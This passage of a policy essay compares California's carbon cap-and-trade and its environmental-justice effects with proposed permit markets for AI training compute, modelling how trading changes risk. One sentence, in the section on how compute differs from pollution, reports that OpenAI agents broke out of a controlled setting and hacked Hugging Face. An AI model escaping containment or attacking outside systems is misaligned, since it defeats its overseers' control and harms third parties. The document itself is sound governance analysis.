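That finding does not show that trading caused the increases. Johnson reports in *The Biggest Fight Over Cap and Trade Isn’t About What You Think* that Cushing herself said so. The economy was recovering from a deep recession, and gas-fired power stations ran more after a large nuclear plant closed. The recession had also left the cap well above actual emissions, so at first the market put little pressure on companies to cut them. A count of facilities is a poor guide to tons emitted, because three small increases can outnumber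 two large cuts.

Hernandez-Cortes and Meng tried to isolate the market's effect. Their 2022 revision compares 106 covered industrial facilities with 226 smaller, exempt ones from 2008 to 2017. Anything affecting both groups, such as the state of the economy, cancels out in the comparison. From 2008 to 2012, greenhouse gas emissions at the covered facilities grew about 19 percentage points a year faster than at the exempt ones. After 2012, they fell about 11 points a year relative to the exempt ones.

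They used a wind model to estimate how the changes in emissions affected air quality, tracing more than two million paths of pollution. They compared the zip codes that California classifies as disadvantaged with all the others. The gap in pollution from the covered plants had been widening before 2013. From 2012 to 2017 it narrowed by about 7 percent a year for fine particles, 6 percent for larger particles and 10 percent for nitrogen oxides. A 2020 version of the paper, which used about 300 covered facilities including power stations, estimated that the gap had narrowed by 21 to 30 percent in total.

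| | Cushing and colleagues | Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Those covered by the market | 106 covered and 226 exempt industrial plants; no refineries or power stations |
| Compared with | The same facilities before 2013 | The trend at exempt facilities |
| Last year of data | 2015 | 2017 |
| Who is exposed | People in nearby neighborhoods | Everyone the wind model says the pollution reaches |
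| Result | Most facilities emitted more, more often in disadvantaged areas | Emissions fell and the gap stopped widening |

The estimates in the 2022 revision also depend heavily on how wind is modeled. When Hernandez-Cortes and Meng replaced the wind model with circles of 1.6, 4 or 10 kilometers around each plant, the estimates varied widely and some changed sign. Every covered plant in their sample polluted both disadvantaged zip codes and others, so looking only at a plant's nearest neighbors misses many of the people it affects.

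Hernandez-Cortes and Meng's design is better for judging cause and effect, but their result is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The change in trend is clear for particles, but the narrowing after 2012 is not statistically distinguishable from zero for particles or nitrogen oxides, so the data would also fit a gap that merely stopped growing. They say the gaps were roughly back at their 2008 levels by 2017, but their fitted trend for fine particles reverses only about 60 percent of the earlier widening.

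The way facilities were selected could also have produced part of the pattern. A plant had to join the market if its emissions were high in any one year between 2009 and 2012, and unusually high years tend to be followed by lower ones. Exempt plants had no such year, so their emissions were more likely to rise later. This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the relative decline at covered plants was steady rather than a single drop after 2012.

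The main sample also produced only 5 percent of the greenhouse gas emissions that California facilities reported before the market began. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng left out refineries and power stations because other climate rules applied to them and could have caused any cuts. This makes it easier to isolate the market's effect, but it excludes the plants that people in Richmond and Wilmington complain about. YES! Magazine reported that Chevron's Richmond refinery released more greenhouse gas in 2017 and 2018 than it had since 2008. Adding the large plants did not change the main findings, but it makes the market's effect hard to separate from that of the other rules.

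The gap also changed differently from place to place, narrowing most in the Central Valley but widening for a cluster of disadvantaged zip codes in Los Angeles County. The study models pollution from estimates of each plant's emissions, which for these facilities are based mostly on fuel use, output and standard emission factors. It would therefore miss leaks and equipment faults that those factors don't capture.

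Limiting carbon proved a weak way to control local pollution. At the average covered plant, greenhouse gas emissions fell by about 43 percent over the five years, but nitrogen oxides fell by only about 15 percent. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng cite a 2022 study by Glenn Sheriff, which found that the market did not widen the gap in exposure to toxic gases between white and minority communities.

### Rules given up for the market

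Many activists object less to the market itself than to what lawmakers traded away for it. California's 2017 law extending the market exempted many plants from additional regulation by local air districts. Katie Valenzuela, who advised legislators at the time, told Johnson that the deal stopped a rule that would have cut emissions from Bay Area refineries by 20 percent.

Danny Cullenward, an energy economist, made this the center of a harsh attack on Hernandez-Cortes and Meng. He said it was no surprise that the market did better than no policy, which had never been the alternative. In their 2022 revision, Hernandez-Cortes and Meng concede that some other statewide climate policy would probably have replaced the market, and that nobody knows which. They therefore measure change from 2012 levels. They call this conservative, because extending the earlier upward trend would have made the market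 look even better. But it is conservative only compared with having no policy. If the alternative had been strict controls on refineries, the market might have been worse for people living near them, and the study cannot rule that out.

The 2017 deal did include a law on local pollution, Assembly Bill 617, which lets residents of heavily polluted areas help write plans to clean them up. Wilmington, Carson and West Long Beach were among the first places chosen. CalMatters counts five oil refineries, four major freeways and the country's two busiest ports around them. After long negotiations, refinery managers there agreed to halve their emissions of several pollutants by 2030. David Pettit, a lawyer for an environmental group that had supported the 2017 deal, told Johnson that the law had produced many meetings but no tighter rules. Behles, Mohan and Limón, writing for the California Environmental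 Justice Alliance, call the law's implementation flawed.

In 2025, the legislature extended the market to 2045. Senate Bill 840 reserves $250 million a year of auction money for the community air program. Assembly Bill 1207 requires the state to withdraw a permit for each offset a company uses, so offsets no longer raise the total that covered plants can emit. Lawmakers left trading between neighborhoods unrestricted, so a particular refinery can still buy permits.

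The economist James Boyce has suggested requiring emissions in disadvantaged areas to fall at least as fast as the statewide cap, which would in effect create a zone around those areas. A limit on soot or benzene would be more direct, since a plant can cut carbon without cutting either by the same amount. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng similarly recommend separate policies for environmental justice alongside the market.

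### Residents' say in the decision

Economists would ideally let two firms trade permits in minutes without asking anyone, but environmental justice groups want real influence over decisions about pollution in their own neighborhoods. Kaswan points out that public participation in each trade would be a large transaction cost, much like the case-by-case approvals that held back the EPA's early trading program.

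Defenders of trading can reply that plants still need ordinary permits for soot and toxic gases, but a plant well below its soot limit can burn more fuel, buy carbon permits to cover it and never face a hearing. They can also reply that the public takes part when the government sets the cap, but residents at those meetings are discussing the state's total, while their main concern may be one chimney.

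Giving affected communities a formal role also doesn't guarantee them influence. California's 2006 law required public workshops in the most polluted regions and an advisory committee with members from those communities. The committee repeatedly asked the state to issue fewer permits and abolish offsets. As of 2020, the state had only tightened the limits on offsets.

### Selling a right to pollute

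The moral objection would apply even if trading made everyone's air cleaner. According to Kaswan, Drury and colleagues argue that a permit turns a wrong into a right. She also reports a related complaint that buyers escape responsibility for their own emissions.

Economists usually answer that ordinary rules also allow pollution, and for free. A plant with a 60-ton limit pays nothing for those 60 tons, while a plant in a market gives up something of value for every ton. The 1990 sulfur law also describes a permit as a limited authorization to emit, not a property right. But someone who thinks each polluter has a duty to clean up its own mess can accept all of this and still object to letting polluters pay to avoid that duty.

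Part of the objection is about money, and free permits strengthen it. In the two-plant example, the 120 permits are worth 72,000 dollars, three times what the cuts cost. If the plants get the permits free but raise prices as though they had paid for them, customers bear the cost and the plants' owners keep the gain. Kaswan reports that some European industries made large windfall profits this way. If the government auctions the permits instead, it collects that money and can return it to the people who pay the higher prices.

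### What exposure data can settle

Exposure data can show whose air got better or worse. To judge whether trading caused the change, researchers must also choose a policy to compare it with, and that choice is partly political.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Trades push pollution into poor neighborhoods | Concentrations by neighborhood, with trading and under a stated alternative | Which alternative is the fair comparison |
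| Trading leaves existing inequality in place | Each group's exposure before and after | How much of the gap a pollution market should have to close |
| A carbon cap ignores co-pollutants | Local pollution from plants that buy permits and plants that sell them | Whether the state would otherwise have kept stricter local rules |
| Residents lose their say | Records of hearings and of what officials changed afterwards; exposure data cannot help | How much say residents are owed |
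| Nobody should sell a right to pollute | None | The whole question |

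## Applying the one-for-one test to AI compute

One-for-one trading of sulfur dioxide permits is safe when, at each receptor, a ton adds the same amount of pollution whichever source it comes from. For compute, a unit has to add the same risk whoever uses it and in whichever training run. This condition holds fairly well if the goal is only to save electricity, as it mainly is for Bornstein and Bedi, although some chips are more efficient than others. If the goal is to prevent dangerous AI, whether the condition holds depends on how risk grows with the size of a run.

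Let *r*(*c*) be the expected harm from a run that uses *c* units of compute. Suppose for now that nothing else about the run matters. The total risk is then

*r*(*c*₁) + *r*(*c*₂) + *r*(*c*₃) + …

with one term for each run. If a developer with a run of *a* units sells *t* of them to a developer with a run of *b* units, the total changes by

[*r*(*b* + *t*) − *r*(*b*)] − [*r*(*a*) − *r*(*a* − *t*)],

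which is the risk the buyer adds minus the risk the seller removes. This is zero for every possible trade only if an extra unit adds the same risk to a run of any size, so that *r* is a straight line. If the curve bends upward, moving compute from a smaller run to a larger one raises the total, and if it bends downward, the same trade lowers it.

### Ten developers and 100 units

The following numbers are illustrative. Ten developers hold permits for 10 units of compute each, and each puts all its compute into one run. One of them then buys 5 units from each of the other nine, so it has 55 and they have 5 each. The cap stays at 100 units. The table gives total risk for four possible curves. Each row has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a row.

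| Risk of a run of *c* units | Ten runs of 10 | After the trade: one run of 55, nine of 5 | After the trade, if the buyer splits its 55 units into eleven runs of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *c*² | 1,000 | 3,250 | 500 |
| √*c* | 31.6 | 27.5 | 44.7 |
| 1 if *c* is at least 50, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The straight line would suit harm that comes from everyday use. If each answer a model gives has the same tiny chance of helping a fraudster, twice as many answers do twice as much harm, whichever company's chips produce them. The square and the threshold would suit dangerous abilities that appear only in large models. The square root would suit risks that come mostly from the number of developers. Each developer might have its model stolen or release it carelessly, and the chance of either may depend little on the size of its training run. Trading that leaves fewer serious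 developers would then reduce the total risk, much as concentrating the smoke in one valley raised the total harvest.

The last column shows that the danger comes from the size of the runs rather than from who holds the permits. A developer can also concentrate compute without buying permits. If each of the ten developers had planned ten runs of 1 unit and merged them into one run of 10, the index based on *c*² would have risen from 100 to 1,000. Plant B did something similar when it released half its annual tons in one winter.

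A threshold also means that whether the trade increases or reduces danger depends on where the danger begins. If it begins at 8 units, all ten runs are dangerous before the trade and only one is afterwards. If it begins at 60, none is dangerous before or after the trade.

A low enough cap could rule out large runs, just as a cap on tons can keep the town's air safe whichever plant ends up with the permits. With danger at 50 units, the cap would have to be below 50, which would halve everybody's compute. The cut would be much larger with real numbers. A company with 100,000 H100 chips could in principle complete about 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so a cap that prevented even one would idle about 97 percent of its capacity.

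### When one dangerous run is enough

Adding the risks of separate runs assumes that ten dangerous runs do ten times the harm of one. That is reasonable for limited accidents, but less so for a catastrophe that could happen only once, where the important number is the chance that at least one run is dangerous.

Suppose runs become dangerous at the same size for every developer, and that size is unknown but equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. A run of *c* units then has a *c* percent chance of being dangerous. Because this chance is proportional to the run's size, the trade leaves the expected number of dangerous runs at one. But it raises the chance of at least one dangerous run from 10 to 55 percent. Before the trade, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten runs are dangerous and a 90 percent chance that none is. Afterwards, there is a 5 percent chance that all ten are dangerous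 and a 50 percent chance that only the largest is.

In this case the risk depends only on the largest run, so a trade does harm if it makes that run larger, but not if it only moves compute among smaller developers. Even a straight-line relationship between compute and risk therefore doesn't justify one-for-one trading if a single disaster would do most of the damage.

### Evidence that large runs are riskier

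All the curves in the table rise with *c*, except where the threshold curve is flat. Evidence that larger runs are riskier therefore doesn't show that trading is dangerous, which is true only if the risk per unit also rises.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute as a sign of risk. It connects the two through a chain of correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if they pursue the wrong goals, and people rely on them more, so their failures matter more. Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before a run starts, the company that rents out the chips can check it, and with given methods nobody can use less of it without getting a weaker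 model. Larger runs also cost more, so a limit on them falls on rich companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the compute costs about 7 million dollars for a run of 10²⁵ operations and 70 million for 10²⁶.

Lawmakers have used the same reasoning. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, made companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ pose a systemic risk. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a way to filter out the many models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. If they are right about those models, *r* is close to zero for small training runs and rises for some larger ones, so its curve must bend upward at some point.

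Where the curve of risk against compute bends upward, and how sharply, is much less clear. In measured relationships between compute and loss, each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the last, so any upward bend must come from the later links, between loss and ability or between ability and risk. Heim and Koessler do report sudden jumps in ability as loss improves gradually, but some of these may come from tests that give credit only for exactly right answers. On a few tasks larger models did worse, at least until they were scaled up further. More capable models may also make fewer mistakes, and Heim and Koessler say there is no data to show whether that outweighs the greater stakes. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of the three correlations is perfect, and they would not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

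Better evidence for an upward bend comes from methods that work best at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word, might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP 4 times as efficient. One run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then be equivalent to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP without the design, while the same compute split into 100,000 runs of 10²⁰ FLOP would be equivalent to only 1.1 × 10²⁵. A buyer who pooled permits would therefore gain more effective compute than the sellers gave up. Developers report many gains of this kind, but a more efficient run is not necessarily more dangerous.

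The strictest limits appear in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous if developers build it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. About 1,000 H100s at full speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two weeks. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much compute.

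The draft states the worry about large runs well but is weak evidence for it. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Although they want to outlaw large runs, they don't think a limit on size would be enough by itself, because the same number of operations produces a stronger model every year. They therefore also want to ban some research on better algorithms.

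### Strong models from smaller runs

Developers' own data have since weakened the case for run size as a guide to risk. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Most of these models would therefore have fallen below the threshold in the 2023 executive order, which California's AI safety law, SB 53, also uses to define a frontier model. Outside estimates of the compute used had usually been too high. Kaplan attributes more of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms than to extra compute.

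Others give higher figures for the largest models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir_Nesov replied that Anthropic had spoken only of "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0. If that is right, the most capable models still come from the largest training runs. But Nesov also guesses that efficiency gains in 2026 would let a developer match that model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

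Data on how fast methods improve support the same conclusion. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth as much compute as in 2019 for the same result. This figure may not apply to the largest models, because the runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and the models were scored on fairly easy tests.

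Such progress loosens a fixed cap on operations every year unless the government keeps lowering it. In the example of the ten developers, suppose methods become twice as efficient, so that 10 units do the work that 20 used to do. If risk equals the square of this effective compute, the index rises from 1,000 to 4,000 without any trade, a larger increase than the trade alone caused. If danger began at 50 units under the old methods, it now begins at 25, and a developer with 10 needs to buy only 15 more to reach it. After a fivefold gain, danger begins at 10 units, so all ten original runs are dangerous. A cap on sulfur dioxide does not loosen in this way, because a ton of the gas does not become more acidic over time.

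This argument counts against a fixed cap more than against the worry about trades. Better methods shift the risk curve, but at any given time a larger run with the same methods still tends to produce a stronger model. Davidson's example suggests that some improvements even make the curve steeper.

The link between loss and capability has weakened more seriously. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems and following instructions. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports from Kaplan's post that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss. Yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them and scores 137, so a limit on loss would have blocked it before the more capable o3.

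Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining compute. In 2024 the later stages usually used about 1 percent as much compute, although they could give a model the same improvement as 5 to 20 times more pretraining compute. Permits that counted only pretraining would now miss a large source of new ability. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward heavier and possibly less safe reinforcement learning. A compute permit would have to cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning. According to backslashN, the 10²⁶ figure for Claude includes both, so counting everything would not by itself have brought those models above the threshold.

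Loss can also fall without an equal gain in ability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, analyzes figures OpenAI published for 13 of its own models. Their loss on a fixed set of data from OpenAI's codebase fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Measures of capability did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, and researchers don't agree on why. A regulator who had fitted a curve in 2025 to predict ability from compute, using loss as the link between them, would have had to redo it within a year.

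### Counting research instead of runs

Another view is that the danger lies in research as a whole, most of which happens outside any one big run. Developers spend compute on thousands of experiments, on generating data and on AI agents that write code. The experiments produce better algorithms, which make every later run stronger. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes that companies disclose how they divide all their compute, perhaps every two weeks, so that governments or the companies themselves can limit the share that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's illustrative figures, a company that races ahead spends 66 percent of its compute on improving capabilities, while one that has slowed down spends 20 percent on that and 51 percent on serving customers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*,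 Anthropic also proposes to publish three measures, one of which is compute allocation.

If this view is right, the one-for-one test gives a different answer. Two units of research compute might be nearly interchangeable, whether they go into one run or twenty. A unit of research compute and a unit that answers customers' questions would not be. Suppose a developer that spends 20 percent of its compute on capabilities research sells 10 units to one that spends 66 percent, and each keeps its percentage. Research compute rises by

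(0.66 − 0.20) × 10 = 4.6 units,

although the total stays the same and no run has to get bigger. This has the same form as the formula for the town's air, with the shares of research in place of the transfer coefficients.

The shares are harder to measure than wind because companies decide what to call research, and a limit would give them a reason to mislabel it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) accept in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that no definition can track exactly which work improves capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that use little compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company may train on its conversations with customers, so they count that part of the compute for serving customers as research. They think companies could cheat under simple record-keeping,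 but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent.

The two views also disagree about how much damage one large purchase can do. If total research drives the danger, a developer that buys 45 units for one very large run may add little more risk than one that spreads them over small experiments. If dangerous abilities first appear in the largest models, the single run is much worse. Both could be true, since researchers find methods through small experiments and then use a large run to turn them into a working system. A permit that counts only total research or only run size would leave the other unrestricted.

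### How compute differs from pollution

A power station's smoke does its harm where it comes down, so a regulator can put a receptor in the affected town. Compute is concentrated in a company's data centers, but the harm can occur anywhere, because a developer can serve a model to customers in every country and a stolen copy works anywhere. Moving a run from one state to another leaves the possible victims the same, although it may change which government can inspect it. Carbon dioxide also does worldwide harm, but that harm doesn't depend on how many chimneys the tons come from, whereas the harm from compute may depend a great deal on how concentrated the compute is.

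The transfer coefficients in the pollution formula stay the same as a plant emits more, but with compute the coefficient may depend on the size of the run. If a run of size *c* has risk *c*², an extra unit adds about the same risk to every run at the start. After the trade, it adds about ten times as much to the run of 55 as to a run of 5, so no fixed trading ratio can be right both before and after the trade.

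The risk from compute also depends on how a company uses it. A ton of sulfur dioxide does the same harm to people's lungs whether it comes from a hospital's boiler or a casino's, but a run that trains a weather model is presumably safer than an equally large run that trains a system to find flaws in software. Heim and Koessler list other influences outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, how well society can withstand attacks, and whether the technology helps defenders more than attackers. Many dangers also arise after training, when a company puts a model to use. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled setting and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said this did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. The agents' actions depended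 on how OpenAI ran them as well as on the size of their training run.

A plant that installs a scrubber emits fewer tons and can sell the permits it no longer needs. But a developer that tests its model more carefully or guards it better uses no less compute, so it has no spare permits to sell. Safeguards may even increase its compute use. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrative disclosures, the programs that check for misuse take up 4 percent of a company's compute.

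Sulfur dioxide also washes out of the air within days, while a trained model lasts until everyone with a copy stops using it. A developer can save a model at the end of the year and continue training it under the next year's permits. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic already continue the pretraining of existing models. A limit on each run therefore has to apply to the total compute that has gone into a model over all years.

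Finally, AI has no equivalent of the dispersion model to supply the coefficients. An air regulator can calculate a coefficient from stack heights and wind, compare the prediction with a monitor's readings, and estimate the harm from health studies of millions of people. The official and proposed limits for AI run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, a hundredfold range, and none of them comes from a measured relationship between compute and harm. The kinds of catastrophe that most worry supporters of such limits have not happened, so there is no data for estimating that relationship. Tests of finished models can help, but they take place after the developer has used the compute, and a permit market requires a measure of the risk when the permits are traded.

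## Choosing a permit design for AI compute

Nobody has run a permit market for AI compute, so the designs exist only as proposals. Most resemble designs that regulators or economists developed for pollution, and the pollution results give some idea of how they would work. The proposals have different aims. One would limit the compute that serves customers, while another would force companies to spend more on it.

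### One-for-one allowances for serving customers

Bornstein and Bedi propose the simplest market. A government would give large AI companies free allowances for electric power, perhaps in one-megawatt blocks, to run the chips that answer customers' requests. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years. Training and research would stay uncapped, because Bornstein and Bedi think capping them would be unrealistic and bad for research.

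Company *i* would receive

*A*ᵢ = *O*ᵢ × *B* × *C*ᵢ

allowances. *O*ᵢ is the number of operations it performs, *B* is a benchmark for the power one operation should need, and *C*ᵢ is normally 1, though the government could raise it for firms that use clean energy or lower it for firms that broke the rules. Suppose the benchmark is 1 and two companies perform 100 operations each. One needs 0.8 units of power per operation and the other needs 1.2. Each gets 100 allowances, so the efficient company can sell its spare 20 to the other. If their electricity is equally clean, the trade does no extra harm to the climate, and one-for-one trading is safe for the same reason as with carbon dioxide.

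The cap is looser than it looks because *O*ᵢ is the company's own use. If both companies double their operations, the formula soon gives them a total of 400 allowances instead of 200. The lead program worked the same way, but lead still fell because the EPA kept cutting the limit per gallon. Here, the government would have to halve the benchmark each time operations doubled just to keep power use constant.

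Bornstein and Bedi prove that their system reduces computation, but the proof treats each company's allowance as a fixed number. In their model, a company that performs *x* operations loses 1/*x*ᵏ from imperfect answers and pays *a* per operation, so it chooses

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)).

If each operation also uses up an allowance worth *b*, *a* + *b* replaces *a*. With *k* = 1 and *b* three times *a*, the company halves its operations. Under the allocation formula, though, an extra operation earns the company more allowances later. A company exactly at the benchmark eventually gets back as many allowances as it uses, so it has little reason to perform fewer operations, but it still has a reason to use less power for each one.

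That is a narrower kind of efficiency than the one Bornstein and Bedi admire in the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose methods get good answers from less computation. A company that halved its operations this way would eventually lose half its allowances. A benchmark per answer would fix this, if regulators could agree on what counts as an answer. Small firms would gain only if they needed less power per operation than large firms, which can more easily afford the newest chips.

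The market would not limit dangerous training runs. It might encourage them slightly, because a company short of allowances could move idle chips from serving customers to research.

### Permits with multipliers

Christoph's proposal would regulate the training runs themselves. A regulator would decide which runs are high-stakes, cap the compute available for them and auction permits. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier for each developer, so a developer with strong safeguards and little risk of misuse would need fewer permits per unit of compute. The multiplier is a damage-based trading ratio that relies on a safety evaluation instead of an air pollution model.

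Christoph gives no figures, so suppose that developer P has a multiplier of 1 and developer Q has a multiplier of 3. There are 40 permits, and each developer plans one run of 10 units, which takes 10 permits for P and 30 for Q. If Q buys 6 permits from P, Q can add 2 units to its run and P must cut 6 units from its own. The table also shows the opposite trade. Its last column assumes that a run's risk rises with its multiplier times the square of its size.

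| | P's run | Q's run | Total compute | Permits used | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| Q buys 6 permits from P | 4 | 12 | 16 | 40 | 448 |
| P buys 6 permits from Q | 16 | 8 | 24 | 40 | 448 |

If risk were proportional to compute and the multipliers were right, neither trade would change total risk. With the squared curve, each trade raises it by 12 percent, because a ratio of 3 is correct only while the two runs are the same size. A stricter ratio could not have offset the risk from Q's purchase, because Q's 2 extra units add 132 to the index and eliminating P's whole run would remove only 100.

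An error in the multiplier does harm even when the curve is a straight line. If Q were really six times as risky as P, Q's purchase would raise total risk from 70 to 76.

Unlike ordinary compute permits, this design rewards safeguards. If safeguards lowered Q's multiplier to 1, Q would need 10 permits instead of 30 and could sell the other 20. But if P bought all 20, its run would grow to 30 units, and the index would reach 1,000.

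The multiplier also has to be set before the run starts, so evaluators would have to judge a developer by its safeguards and earlier models. Every developer would lobby for a lower multiplier. Christoph expects some gaming and compares the permits to banking rules that require more capital against riskier assets. Those risks are also hard to measure and the rules are hard to enforce, but he argues that imperfect pricing is still better than none. His argument is reasonable when the errors are small, but harder to accept if the market mainly finances the largest run.

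A regulator could skip the multiplier and limit risk directly, as ambient permits do with concentration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think this would be the best regime if governments could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require each company to keep that risk below 1 percent a month. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such assessments are subjective and that the system would be vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Risks from separate companies also add up, like pollution from several factories upwind of a town. If five companies each had a 1 percent risk every month, and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 45 percent.

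### Zones by use

A regulator could divide AI compute by purpose, much as pollution permit systems divide the map into zones. Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of its compute that a company can use for capabilities research. The company would log who started each job, on which chips and with what data. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the results. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would cause about a year's delay in the "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up as AI takes over AI research. They don't expect a year to be enough and would use it to set up something more durable.

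This limits each company separately and allows no trading. To turn it into a market, the regulator would first have to replace the 15 percent share with a fixed number of chip-hours, because a company that doubles its chips also doubles the amount the share allows. It would then need a rule for when a permit for one use can cover another, perhaps a one-way rule like RECLAIM's, under which a research permit could cover chips that serve customers but a customer permit could never cover research.

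Auditors would also have to check more than a smokestack monitor does. They must confirm both what the visible chips are doing and that no chips are hidden (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). The technical tools for verifying a training pause are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville) 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert.

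Without trading, the cap limits how much compute each developer can use for research. Trading would remove that limit. Under a 15 percent cap, ten developers with 10 units of compute each could use 1.5 units each for research. If they could trade, one developer could acquire the combined allowance of 15 units and train a model with ten times as much compute. This matters most if the danger comes from the largest training run.

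Setting the boundary is as hard as dividing a pollution cap among zones. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for everything else, a third of the cap that Dean and Larsen, two of those colleagues, used in November. Under the August plan, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, to discourage them from disguising capabilities research as safety work.

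*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models what a regulator would need to know to divide compute well. A lab splits its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and the regulator limits both the service customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Extra compute for safety should come only from customers if finishing the period of rapid AI progress would improve their service enough. Otherwise, some should also come from capabilities research. The regulator therefore has to estimate the value of models that nobody has built. In the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting chance. The starting chances are assumptions, so these results mainly show how the choices interact.

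A boundary between uses is also easier to cross than one between places, because companies can redirect compute faster than they can move a factory. The AI Futures Project's suggestions for further work, *Plan A*, report an objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the compute held back from research "dry tinder" because companies could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down.

The title refers to a plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. The plan also raises the possibility of cap-and-trade for ordinary phones and computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the reasoning. Training one frontier model would currently take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, which nobody could do in secret. If production were heading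 toward twice its current level, a secret project might become possible. Governments could then cap ordinary consumer chips and allow trading under the cap, without limiting chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI, which in pollution terms have a transfer coefficient of zero.

This would be a market inside one zone, presumably among chip makers. To extend it to data centers, the regulator would need an exchange rate between a phone's chip and an AI chip. Raw speed would be a poor basis for this rate, because slow connections and small memories make linked phones much less useful than their total speed suggests. The rate would also change as engineers got better at linking phones.

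### A ceiling on any single run

A local limit for compute would cap the size of each training run, however many permits a developer held. The post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, recommends such a ceiling as a backstop to a hard cap on a company's total research compute and a progressive tax below that cap. In the earlier example of ten developers with 10 units each, a ceiling of 20 would still allow trade but rule out the run of 55. The regulator would need to know roughly what size of run becomes dangerous, but not how much each developer values compute. The ceiling would not restrict small experiments, so methods would keep improving. Felipecalerof suggests caps that rise at an adjustable rate, though even a constant cap would become less restrictive as methods improved. Lifland warns that delaying only training runs builds up a "software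 overhang", a stock of unused improvements that could produce a sudden jump when larger runs resume.

The table shows the results of applying each rule to those ten developers, assuming that a developer with enough permits can rent the chips it needs. The risk index is the sum of the squared sizes of the runs.

| Rule | Largest possible run | Highest possible index | What the regulator must measure |
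|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units each, no trading | 10 | 1,000 | Each developer's compute |
| 100 one-for-one permits | 100 | 10,000 | Each developer's compute |
| Allowances for serving customers only | 100, since training is exempt | 10,000 | Power used to serve customers |
| 100 risk-weighted permits | 100 at a multiplier of 1, 33 at 3 | 10,000 | Compute and the quality of safeguards |
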